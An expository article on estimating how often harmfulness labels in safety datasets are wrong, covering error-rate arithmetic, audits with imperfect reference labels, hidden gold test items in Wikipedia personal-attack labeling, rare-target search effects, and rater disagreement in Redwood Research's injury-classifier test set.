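# Measuring How Often Harmfulness Labels Are Wrong: Audits, Relabeling and the Problem of Rare Cases

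## What counts as a wrong harmfulness label

A harmfulness label is a recorded verdict, by a person or a model, that a text is harmful or harmless under a stated guideline. Developers use thousands of these labels to train and test language models and safety classifiers, the programs that screen what users write to a language model and what it writes back. Some of the labels are wrong. A classifier trained on wrong labels learns some of the mistakes, and scores from a test with wrong labels partly reflect the labeling errors. Measuring how many labels are wrong is hard because someone has to decide what the right label would have been, and because the harmful texts that matter most may be so rare that a random check finds hardly any of them.

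### How a text gets its label

Labeling begins with a written guideline that defines which kinds of text count as harmful. Raters, who may be crowd workers, experts or language models, then label each text. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes the traditional pipeline for moderating online content, in which human experts label content according to the guideline and a classifier learns the guideline only indirectly, from their labels.

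Many datasets collect several verdicts per text and combine them into one label. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes one such dataset, 34,248 samples that NVIDIA built for training safety classifiers. Twelve human raters gave at least three verdicts on each item, and the majority decided between safe and unsafe. Raters who were unsure could choose "Needs Caution". Quality checks covered 10–15% of each batch, and agreement between raters was about 74%. The raters judged whole conversations, which can be unsafe because of the user's request even when the model properly refuses. So when the majority had called a conversation unsafe, a panel of three language models decided whether the answer itself was harmful.

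A text's label also depends on the rule for combining raters' votes. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) takes the majority verdict on the Aegis2.0 prompts and counts a tie as unsafe. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a project on Polish text, puts a text in a harm category only if at least 60% of raters put it there. If two of four raters see hate speech in a text, it counts as harmful under the first rule and harmless under the second.

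Some teams use models for all the labeling. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test, five language models labeled each item under stated rules, and the majority set the label. Ten human raters per item agreed with that label 81.6% of the time on average, but this figure doesn't show who was wrong when they disagreed. Other teams use adjudication, in which a more trusted judgment settles disagreements. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two raters independently labeled posts from the social network Bluesky. On the randomly chosen posts, they initially disagreed 31 times. Discussion settled 21 of these disagreements and led the team to sharpen the guideline, and a third rater decided the other ten.

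### Error, ambiguity and changed guidelines

A harmfulness label is wrong if it differs from what the guideline, carefully applied, requires. This definition doesn't address whether the guideline is wise, but it assumes that one exists and that the raters' job was to apply it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this prescriptive labeling and contrast it with descriptive labeling, which asks raters for their own view. If twenty raters are asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and only one says yes, that answer may still be accurate.

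In their experiment, three groups of 20 raters labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The group with detailed guidelines reached 93.7% average agreement. The group that gave personal opinions reached 73.9%, and a group with only a short definition of hate speech did no better, at 72.5%. High agreement doesn't prove that labels are correct, since twenty people can misread a rule in the same way. But without detailed instructions, there is often little basis for calling a label wrong. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that two popular safety datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, come with safe/unsafe verdicts but no detailed labeling guidelines. An auditor of such a dataset has to supply a guideline, so some of the "errors" the audit finds will be differences between that guideline and whatever the original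 raters had in mind.

Some labels are wrong by any definition because the rater misunderstood the task. Oesterling and colleagues studied DICES, a dataset in which 123 raters judged the chatbot's response in each of 350 conversations. Some raters systematically marked conversations unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even though the chatbot's response was fine.

Other mismatches involve borderline cases. Some DICES raters marked responses unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The experts labeled these responses safe, but the policy was ambiguous about whether deflecting was enough, so two careful raters could disagree without either making a mistake. A changed guideline can also create a mismatch. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) gives the example of an advertisement for solar panels, which may fall into a different class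 once a platform revises its policy. The old label would then be out of date, though it was correct when the rater recorded it. *CoPE* (2025), a small labeling model, relies on this in training, where the same content has different labels under different policies, each of them correct. In *Case as Judge* (2026), moderators search the stored cases for those that a revised rule might affect and update them. But relabeling old data is often impractical, according to *Policy-as-Prompt*, so a long-lived dataset may well mix labels from several versions of its guideline.

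A mismatch between labels is not enough to tell a mistake from an honest disagreement. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) therefore asked annotators to check their own work. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed all the reasons with the names removed. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason for it, and 129 of 878 distinct labels were errors. That share does not carry over to other datasets, because the pairs were ones on which people were already known to differ. The check also misses errors by annotators who still misunderstand the instructions, since they will approve their own mistakes. Even so, much of the disagreement remained after this check. Xu, T.Y.S.S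 and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite a similar result for two datasets of human preferences between chatbot answers, where raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples and pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Researchers also try to separate errors from disagreement with statistical models of raters, which use only the pattern of labels.

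### The rates, in one example

Suppose a dataset holds 100,000 texts, of which 1% are harmful. The raters miss 20% of the harmful texts and wrongly flag 0.5% of the rest. Each text falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is harmful and whether the raters flagged it.

| | Labeled harmful | Labeled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | *a* = 800 | *b* = 200 | 1,000 |
| Truly harmless | *c* = 495 | *d* = 98,505 | 99,000 |
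| Total | 1,295 | 98,705 | *N* = 100,000 |

The 200 are misses and the 495 are false flags. The main rates follow from the cells:

- Prevalence, the share of texts that are truly harmful: $\pi = (a+b)/N$ = 1%.
- Miss rate, the share of truly harmful texts labeled harmless: $m = b/(a+b)$ = 20%.
- False-flag rate, the share of truly harmless texts labeled harmful: $f = c/(c+d)$ = 0.5%.
- Overall error rate, the share of all labels that are wrong: $e = (b+c)/N$ = 0.695%, or about 0.7%.

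Someone who uses the dataset sees only the recorded labels, so they have reason to read the table by columns. Of the 1,295 "harmful" labels, $c/(a+c)$ = 38% are wrong. Of the 98,705 "harmless" labels, $b/(b+d)$ = 0.2% are wrong. Other fields report the complements of these error rates, and *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody and Huang, 2023) sets out the terms for them. Recall is $1-m$, specificity is $1-f$, precision is the share of "harmful" labels that are right, and negative predictive value is the share of "harmless" labels that are right.

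A vendor could truthfully advertise these labels as 99.3% accurate. A buyer who wants to know how much dangerous text got through would learn nothing from that, because the overall error rate is a weighted average of the miss rate and the false-flag rate:

$$e = \pi m + (1-\pi) f$$

When 1% of texts are harmful, the miss rate gets only 1% of the weight in the overall error rate. A second team that missed 600 of the 1,000 harmful texts and wrongly flagged only 95 harmless ones would have the same overall error rate, 0.695%, with a miss rate of 60%. A rater who marked every text harmless without reading any of them would have an overall error rate of 1%.

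The overall error rate also changes with the mix of texts. Builders of training sets often include a much higher share of harmful text than ordinary traffic contains, and only 55% of the texts in the *Bielik Guard* data are safe. On a dataset that is 45% harmful, raters with the same 20% miss rate and 0.5% false-flag rate would have an overall error rate of 9.3%. About 14% of their "harmless" labels would be wrong, compared with less than 1% of their "harmful" labels. The miss rate and the false-flag rate do not depend on prevalence in this way, provided that the truth about each text is known, so they are usually the better figures to carry from one dataset to another.

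Researchers who study noisy labels put the same information in a transition matrix, which gives the probability of each recorded label for each true class. With the true class in the rows, harmful first, the example becomes

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1-m & m \\ f & 1-f \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & 0.20 \\ 0.005 & 0.995 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row adds up to 1. This is the layout in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021); *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) has the true class in the columns, so it pays to check before reading off a number. Anyone who knows the matrix can work back from the recorded labels to the true prevalence:

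$$\pi = \frac{r - f}{1 - m - f}$$

Here $r$ is the share of texts labeled harmful, 1.295% in the example, and the formula gives the correct prevalence of 1%. However, the result is sensitive to the assumed false-flag rate. An analyst who believed that rate to be 1% instead of 0.5% would get a prevalence of 0.37%.

Both papers assume class-dependent noise, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the text's true class. This is plainly a simplification for harmfulness, since a veiled threat is easier to miss than an open one. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* defends the assumption as effective in practice even where noise may vary from item to item. The assumption may be good enough for training a classifier, but it could mislead an audit. The 20% in the matrix is an average, and it could hide a miss rate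 near zero for slurs and a very high one for some unusual kind of harm.

### Random audits and their reference labels

Filling in the four cells for a real dataset would require checking every text, so auditors check a sample instead. In a random sample, every text has the same chance of selection, and the share of wrong labels in the sample estimates the share in the whole dataset. Any other selection method makes this estimate unreliable unless the auditor knows each text's chance of selection and corrects for it. *GLiGuard* (2026), for instance, analyzes prompts on which a safety classifier disagreed with a benchmark's labels. A notable portion of the classifier's apparent false alarms were prompts about topics such as covert poisoning or planned theft that the benchmark had labeled safe. This is good evidence that the benchmark contains doubtful labels, but it doesn't provide an estimate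 of how many.

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 of the 100,000 texts at random and finds seven wrong labels. The estimated error rate is 0.7%, but another sample might have contained four errors, or eleven. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this variation. Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions, gives an interval from about 0.3% to 1.4%. If many auditors each drew a sample and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of errors found and $n$ the sample size, gives 0.2% to 1.2%. It fails badly when an audit finds no errors, because the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. Both intervals are for the overall error rate. Only about ten of the 1,000 texts would be truly harmful, which is far too few to estimate the miss rate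 precisely.

The interval also depends on the auditor being right about every text. The auditor's label is a reference label, a more trusted label used to check the first one. It may come from an expert, several raters together or a longer look at the guideline, and it can be wrong. Medicine has long had this problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that perfect reference standards are rare and that even a tissue sample can miss the disease. Foody and Huang report disagreement between experts of up to 25% in some medical research.

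When harmful texts are rare, a small error rate in the reference labels can greatly inflate the measured miss rate. Suppose auditors relabel all 100,000 texts from the earlier example. They recognize every harmful text but wrongly call 1% of the harmless ones harmful, independently of the first raters' mistakes. That adds 990 texts to the 1,000 that really are harmful. The first raters had correctly labeled about 985 of those 990 as harmless, but these labels now count as misses. Together with the 200 real misses, they bring the apparent miss rate to 1,185 out of 1,990, or 60%, while the true rate is still 20%.

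Mistakes that the auditors share with the first raters have the opposite effect, making the labels look more accurate than they are. If the auditors overlook exactly the 200 harmful texts that the first raters overlooked, and get everything else right, the measured miss rate is zero. Some overlap is likely whenever auditors and raters have the same training, or when both are language models that tend to miss the same kinds of text. In Foody and Huang's simulations, independent reference errors commonly made a classification look worse than it was, while strongly correlated ones made it look better. In their extreme case, a classifier no better than a coin toss scored fairly high on a common summary measure because it shared its errors with a reference that was 30% wrong.

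Some formulas correct accuracy estimates for errors in the reference standard. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares three of them. All three require that the test's errors be independent of the reference's and that the analyst already know the reference's error rates. Those rates usually have to come from an earlier validation study, which needed its own reference.

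## Hidden test items in the labeling of Wikipedia comments

The most direct way to find out how often raters are wrong is to test them while they work. Organizers mix in gold items, which are texts that already have reference labels, without telling the raters which texts these are. Crowdwork platforms use gold items mainly to catch careless workers, but organizers can also use the answers to estimate label error.

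### The personal-attack data

An early, large example comes from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and one another. To estimate how common personal attacks were among 63 million comments, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, paid crowd workers to label 115,737 of them, then trained a classifier on the results to label the rest. The raters answered the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" The team had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. The paper acknowledges that raters who agreed with one another may still have understood an attack differently from Wikipedia's editors.

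In a random sample of 37,611 comments, only about 340 (0.9%) were attacks according to most of their raters. So few examples would have given a classifier little to learn from, so the team added 78,126 comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. Attacks made up 16.9% of these added comments and 11.7% of the whole dataset.

Before starting, each rater answered ten test questions from a set balanced between attacks and harmless comments. Raters who scored below 70% could not take part, which removed about the worst 2%. Further test questions appeared at random during the work, at a rate of 10%. At least ten raters labeled each comment.

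The balance in the entry test matters because a rater who calls everything harmless would fail a balanced test, but would usually get full marks on ten comments from the random sample. A ten-question test is still a coarse filter. Suppose five of the questions are attacks, and a rater never flags a harmless comment but misses 40% of attacks. This rater needs to catch only two of the five attacks to pass, and would do so about 91% of the time. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later used a ten-question test too.

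To check the quality of the labels, Wulczyn and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how often two verdicts on the same comment differ, and $D_e$ is how often they would differ if the verdicts were shuffled at random among the comments. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The Wikipedia raters reached 0.45, in line with other crowdsourced studies of toxic behavior. If 12% of verdicts were "attack", for instance, shuffled verdicts would differ about 21% of the time, and an alpha of 0.45 would mean that the actual verdicts differed about 12% of the time. So two raters could agree on 88% of comments and still have a fairly low alpha, because most comments are plainly harmless.

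The team also collected 20 verdicts on each of 8,000 comments, treated ten of them as the reference, and checked how well the other ten predicted the majority verdict of the reference. The chance that a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment was 88.5% with a single rater and 98.5% with the average of ten. Ten raters are clearly more consistent than one, but the reference verdicts came from the same pool of raters. Gold items can also expose misreadings that most raters share, if the reference labels come from outside the pool. Wulczyn and colleagues used their gold items to screen raters and did not report how often raters got them wrong.

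### From gold items to an error rate

To estimate label error, the organizers first choose the gold texts and settle their reference labels, ideally by having several experts apply the guideline independently and then adjudicating the differences. They need harmful texts to measure the miss rate and harmless texts to measure the false-flag rate. They then mix these texts into the raters' regular work in the same format, count each rater's misses and false flags, and pool the counts across raters.

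Suppose raters give one verdict on each of 50 harmful gold items and miss three. The estimated miss rate is 3/50, or 6%. The exact binomial interval, which is more cautious than Wilson's formula for small samples, runs from about 1% to 17%. Using four times as many items would roughly halve its width. With 12 misses on 200 items, the interval would run from about 3% to 10%.

The estimate for any single rater is much less precise. The 4,053 Wikipedia raters averaged nearly 300 verdicts each, so a typical rater would have seen around 30 hidden questions. If 15 of those were attacks and the rater missed one, the interval for their miss rate would run from 0.2% to 32%. That is precise enough to catch someone clicking at random, but not to distinguish a good rater from a mediocre one.

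Suppose that raters also wrongly flag one of 50 harmless gold items. If 1% of the dataset's texts are harmful, its overall error rate is 0.01 × 6% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2%, rather than the 4% that raters got wrong on the 100 gold items. Even this estimate is imprecise, because the interval for the false-flag rate runs from 0.05% to 11%. At 1% prevalence, anywhere from 5% to 92% of the "harmful" labels could be wrong. Harmless texts are easy to find, so there is little reason to use only 50 of them.

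More answers don't necessarily solve the problem. A project the size of the Wikipedia one yields more than 100,000 answers to hidden questions, but if they all concern the same 200 texts, they mostly show very precisely how raters handle those texts. The interval should reflect the number of different texts as well as the number of answers.

The pooled rate also measures errors in single verdicts, but many datasets publish the majority label. If three raters each miss 6% of harmful texts independently, their majority misses only about 1%. But if they all miss the same texts, their majority also misses 6%. Organizers can find out which case is closer to the truth by having several raters label each gold item and combining their verdicts by the project's usual rule.

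Finally, the organizers should not use the same test to remove raters and to estimate the accuracy of those who remain. If every rater is right 80% of the time and those who score below 70% on ten questions have to leave, the rest will average 83% on that test, only because the unlucky ones have gone. The organizers would then put the error rate at 17% when it is still 20%. They need new gold items for the estimate.

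### Gold that is too clear

These calculations assume that gold items are as difficult as the rest of the data, but they are usually easier. Wulczyn and colleagues found that most comments did not get a unanimous verdict, and suggested that such comments may have "no single true class". Dismissing a rater over a comment like that would be unfair, so organizers have good reason to pick clear cases as test questions. Google's patent filing *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* describes automatically removing gold items that are "too subjective".

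Using only clear-cut test items makes sense for deciding which raters to keep, but it understates how often they make errors. Suppose that 80% of the harmful texts in a dataset are blunt insults, of which raters miss 2%, and 20% are veiled threats, of which they miss 40%. The true miss rate is 9.6%, but a test made up entirely of blunt insults would give an estimate of about 2%. Adding more insults to the test would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

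To measure how often labels are wrong, the organizers should draw test items at random from the dataset, have experts decide the correct labels, and keep the difficult texts in. If the experts can't settle on a label for a text, the organizers should report it separately instead of dropping it. They can still use a different, clearer set to screen raters.

When harm is rare, experts must read many randomly chosen comments to find enough attacks to use as test items. At the rate found in the random Wikipedia sample, they would have to read about 5,600 comments to find 50 attacks, compared with only about 300 among the comments by blocked users. However, the attacks of blocked users may be unusually blatant, since Wulczyn and colleagues estimated that fewer than a fifth of attacks led to a warning or a block within a week. To reduce the reading without assuming that blocked users' attacks are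 typical, an auditor could use test items from both groups, estimate a miss rate for each, and weight the two rates by the number of attacks each group contributes to the full set of comments.

### Gold that raters recognize

Raters may also work out which items are tests. Each ordinary comment goes to a limited number of raters, while the small set of gold items recurs across many more, so workers who compare notes can identify the gold. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) showed in *All That Glitters Is Gold* that colluding workers could exploit the limited size of the gold set in this way. Their later paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020), presents a system that makes the comparison through a browser plug-in and a shared server. The team tested it on data from a real crowdsourcing platform. Workers who used the system spent more time on the gold items but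 did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. This improves the dataset but makes the estimated error rate too low, because raters who take extra care over gold items will make fewer mistakes on them than on the rest.

Organizers can try to generate new test items faster than raters can learn to recognize them. *Programmatic Gold* (Oleson and colleagues, 2011) proposes using software to alter items with known answers so that the right answer changes in a known way. With talk-page comments, a program could add an insult to "Thanks for fixing the dates", turning a harmless comment into an attack no rater has seen. Organizers can also target the alterations at mistakes that raters often make. But a pasted-in insult may be easier to spot than a naturally written one, and the method only covers kinds of harm that its designers thought of. It also doesn't fully solve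 the recognition problem, since Checco and colleagues report that their attack, which identifies test items, still works against various forms of programmatic generation.

It is probably more useful to retire gold items before they become familiar, as the Google filing proposes, and to replace them with newly adjudicated texts. The items used to teach raters should also be separate from those used to measure them, because explaining an answer reveals which item was the test. Teaching items don't need to be secret. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, openly shown gold and refinements of it improved accuracy by 7% when workers drew boxes around objects in images.

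### Rare targets

Test questions that contain attacks also change how often raters see attacks. If 10% of the items are test questions and half of those are attacks, raters labeling the random Wikipedia sample would see attacks in about 5.8% of their items, compared with 0.9% in the sample itself. They might then miss fewer attacks, because people often overlook things they rarely encounter.

In the best-known demonstration, *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) ran a similar experiment with 20 people in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. Mitroff later studied still rarer targets in a game whose players looked for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science describes this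 work in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

| Experiment | Share of targets missed, by how often they appeared |
|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, first experiment | 7% at 50% prevalence; 30% at 1% |
| Wolfe and colleagues, second experiment | 11% at 44%; 25% at 10%; 52% at 1% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, answers final | 10% at 50%; 19% at 10%; 31% at 2% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, answers reversible | 4% at 50%; 10% at 10%; 10% at 2% |
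| Mitroff's game (Association for Psychological Science) | 8% above 1%; 73% below 0.15% |

Mitroff's *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection of each kind of target closely followed the logarithm of its frequency. This result is the most worrying for harmfulness labels, because raters who see plenty of insults might still overlook a kind of harm that comes up once in a thousand texts.

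Trained people also show the prevalence effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it among airport security staff, and Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found it among breast-cancer specialists. According to a summary of their study, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work but 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

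Some attempts to replicate the effect have failed. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, rarity did not increase misses even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that many misses in their experiment were slips of the hand, since people who could reverse their answers mostly corrected them. But in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, rarity still increased misses when people could correct their answers.

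*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It analyzed sensitivity, which is how well people tell targets from other items, separately from the criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they report a target. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it made people much more reluctant to report a target (standardized effect 1.8, 95% interval 1.5 to 2.1). The true effect may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects, which can be a sign of publication bias, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

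It is less clear whether the effect carries over to reading comments. Someone searching a picture may give up before looking at the target, while a rater usually reads the whole comment and then decides whether it is harmful enough to flag. Caruso and colleagues describe research that found the opposite effect in this kind of sorting task. When people classify items one at a time along a continuum without feedback, they apply a category more broadly when it becomes rarer. If comment raters behave this way, they would wrongly flag more comments when harm is rare, and adding harmful test items could make them miss more harmful comments.

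In the meta-analysis, people shifted further toward answering "no target" when they were told after every item whether they had been right, presumably because this kept confirming how rare targets were. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) found that both novices and experts adjusted their threshold to prevalence only when they received feedback.

The closest experimental parallel to gold items is in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Participants searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers scattered 50 extra displays with known targets among 150 ordinary ones. In one experiment, this raised the share of targets found in the ordinary displays from 69% to 74%. The extra displays also helped when they came without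 feedback and looked like all the others, as gold items do, so the researchers concluded that they worked mainly by making the targets seem more common.

However, when the extra displays contained only one of the two target letters, people got no better at finding the other. If the same is true of text, gold full of insults would make raters better at catching insults but not veiled threats. The measured miss rate would then be too low for the threats, and the same could happen with catastrophic examples seeded into a labeling job. The gold would need to include the rare kinds of harm, with a separate miss rate for each.

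A miss rate measured with hidden test items present also may not hold once they are removed. Airports avoid this problem by making the tests permanent. Many countries require a system that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tells screeners when they have caught one. A labeling project could also keep its tests permanently, or it could keep the share of harmful test items close to the real prevalence, although collecting enough answers would take far longer with the second option. For text, it is uncertain whether a higher share of harmful items makes raters miss more or fewer of them, so I would put more trust in a direct test, in which comparable groups of raters label the same harmful test items in batches with different shares of harmful text.

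Other ways of reducing misses have a mixed record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments by Wolfe's group in which neither forcing people to slow down nor having two people search together reduced misses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues cite conflicting results on having two people search. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

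## Two independent labels per item in Redwood Research's injury dataset

Organizers can do without gold items if they have two raters label every text independently and count how often the raters disagree. When two raters disagree about a text and the guideline determines the correct label, one of them must be wrong. In 2022 Redwood Research collected two labels on each of 100,033 short passages of fiction, enough to show what disagreement can and cannot reveal about label error.

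### The injury project

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted to build a system that almost never failed in one particular way. They chose physical injury in stories as a stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model took three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. A classifier then checked whether the new sentence introduced an injury, and the system drew new sentences until the classifier accepted one. To make the classifier more reliable, contractors wrote injuries that it missed, and the team retrained it on these examples, a technique called adversarial training.

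Raters had a fairly detailed guideline. They were to follow the "most natural interpretation" of the text and answer yes if the last sentence described a person or animal being hurt in some new way, or showed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. The harm had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted, and a separate document covered edge cases.

More than 100 raters worked on the project, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Before starting, raters had to match the staff's answers on ten gold items, and the staff later audited some of their work. The team called the three sentences plus the continuation a snippet, and raters did not know a snippet's source. In the training data, 89% of the snippets got only one label. When a snippet had conflicting labels, the team used a staff member's label if there was one. Otherwise, it used the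 most common label, or the more injurious label if there was a tie.

The team took more care with the test set. They drew the snippets at random, without favoring violent stories, and 2,447 of them (2.4%) were labeled "injurious". Two raters labeled each snippet. They disagreed on 391 (0.391%), and a third person decided those cases. This person is called a tie-breaker in the paper's main text but "a more trusted auditor" in the appendix, so it is unclear whether the third verdict was adjudication or one more vote.

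This is excellent agreement by the usual standards. The counts imply a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.91 or 0.92, twice the 0.45 that Wulczyn and colleagues found for personal attacks on Wikipedia.

Raters disagreed much more often about the adversarial examples in the test data, differing on 351 (10.2%). Those figures imply about 3,440 examples, but the paper lists only 1,584 and does not explain the gap. If all 351 disagreements are among the 1,584 listed examples, the rate is 22%.

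### From disagreement to error

The simplest model assumes that each rater has the same chance $e$ of being wrong about any snippet, and that the two raters' errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreements $d$ is

$$d = 2e(1-e)$$

With $d$ = 0.391%, each rater is wrong about 0.2% of the time. The chance that both are wrong about the same snippet is $e^2$, so the expected number of such snippets in the whole test set is about 0.4. If the third person decided the disagreements correctly, the final labels would be almost perfect.

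However, this model assumes that raters are as likely to err on an injury as on a harmless snippet. Each rater would then miss only about five of the 2,447 injuries and wrongly flag about 190 harmless snippets. Suppose instead that every disagreement concerns a real injury that one of the two raters overlooked. The miss rate $m$ then follows from the injuries alone:

$$2m(1-m) = \frac{391}{2447}$$

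This gives a miss rate of about 8.8% for each rater. Both would miss the same injury with probability $m^2$, which comes to about 19 injuries. The 2,447 would not include those 19, since nobody found them. Correcting for this lowers the miss rate to 8.7%, but the estimate of injuries missed by both raters stays at about 19. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many animals escaped two rounds of trapping.

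The general formula combines the two kinds of error, with $\pi$ for prevalence and $f$ for the false-flag rate:

$$d = 2\pi m(1-m) + 2(1-\pi)f(1-f)$$

Even if the prevalence is known, this is one equation with two unknowns, and many combinations fit the same 391 disagreements.

| Assumption about the 391 disagreements | Miss rate per rater | False-flag rate per rater | Snippets both raters get wrong |
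|---|---|---|---|
| All concern harmless snippets | 0% | 0.2% | 0.4 |
| Errors are equally likely on every snippet | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4 |
| Half concern injuries | 4.2% | 0.1% | about 4 |
| All concern injuries | 8.8% | 0% | about 19 |

The disagreements probably include both missed injuries and harmless snippets marked as injuries by mistake. Raters can easily overlook an injury that the story only hints at. But harmless snippets outnumber injuries by about 40 to 1, so if raters clicked the wrong button on one harmless snippet in a thousand, those misclicks alone would account for half of the disagreements.

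The third person's rulings could narrow this down. The raters' main problem was misses if nearly all of the 391 snippets were ruled injuries, and false flags if nearly all were ruled harmless. Ziegler and colleagues give the number of disagreements but not how the rulings came out. One more blind label on each of the 391 would also distinguish these cases. A third rater with the same 8.8% miss rate would label about 357 of them as injuries if they were all real injuries, and about one if they were all harmless.

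### Mistakes that both raters make

All of these estimates assume that the two raters err independently. An identity in *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* (2026), a paper on an unrelated labeling problem, shows how much depends on this assumption. For any two sets of yes-or-no labels,

$$d = e_1 + e_2 - 2j$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two error rates and $j$ is the share of items that both get wrong. Rearranged, the average error rate of the two raters is $d/2 + j$. For Redwood's raters, that is 0.2% plus an unknown amount. So the 0.2% from the simplest model is really a minimum, and the data contain no information about how far above it the true rate lies.

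The unknown amount, $j$, also matters most to anyone using the dataset, because the third person looked only at disagreements and could not correct a label that both raters got wrong. If the third person was always right, $j$ equals the error rate of the final labels.

Raters can make the same mistakes without talking to each other, because some texts are harder than others. Suppose every rater catches all the plain injuries, but 782 other injuries are only hinted at, and each rater catches half of those. Two raters would disagree on 391 of the hinted injuries, both catch about 196 and both miss about 196. With 1,860 plain injuries, this would produce the figures that Redwood reported, 391 disagreements and 2,447 positives. But the final labels would be missing about 196 injuries instead of 19, or about 7% of all injuries.

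A shared misunderstanding is worse, since it may cause no disagreement. If all the raters had forgotten that illness counts as an injury, they would have agreed that a sentence about a fever was harmless. Redwood's raters worked from the same instructions and had passed the same ten-item test, and 25 people did nearly all of the work. They also saw an injury in only about one snippet in 40. If rarity makes people more reluctant to report a target, as it did in the visual-search experiments, it would have affected both raters of a snippet.

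The disagreement rate can also overstate the error rate, since many disagreements may be legitimate differences in judgment, as in *VariErr NLI*. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments in context, annotators were asked to explain their disagreements, and they sometimes accepted each other's answers as equally correct. They had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. Correcting errors and counting compatible answers as agreement brought agreement to at least 72% on every question. Redwood's yes-or-no question left less room for compatible answers, but still plenty of room for different interpretations.

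Raters of Redwood's training data could answer "Unsure", but a miscommunication with the labeling company removed that option from the test set, which hid this ambiguity. Two raters had to guess on borderline snippets, so whether they agreed was partly luck. In an interview with Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, the lead researcher said that the project had ended up with an "expansive definition of injury". He thought counting ambiguous cases as injuries made sense in training because it taught the classifier to be cautious. For the test, he would have preferred a narrow definition covering only the failures that really mattered.

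### Two or three misses

The labels had to be very accurate because the classifiers made few mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues compared four classifiers, one trained only on ordinary stories and three also trained on adversarial examples. Each missed two or three of the 2,447 labeled injuries, a miss rate of about 0.1%. The final labels are accurate enough to support this figure if they contain 0.4 errors, but if labelers missed 19 injuries, that is several times as many as each classifier missed.

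The effect of those 19 on the result depends on whether the classifiers rejected them. The team had set the classifiers to be very cautious, and they rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. If the first classifier treated the 19 like ordinary harmless text, it accepted about 14 of them, which would raise its misses from 2 to about 16. Redwood's estimate of the share of accepted sentences that still contain an injury would then rise from about 0.003% to roughly 0.02%. If the classifier rejected all 19, it would still have 2 misses, and those apparent false alarms would be correct rejections. In the example with 196 hidden injuries, assuming that the classifier treated them like harmless text gives nearly 150 misses and a failure rate of around 0.2%, compared with 2.4% for the story generator without a filter.

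A cautious classifier might well catch hints that tired people overlook, but it was trained on human labels, so it may have learned to overlook the same hints. The published confidence interval for the first classifier, 0 to 0.007%, does not resolve this question because it was calculated on the assumption that every label is correct.

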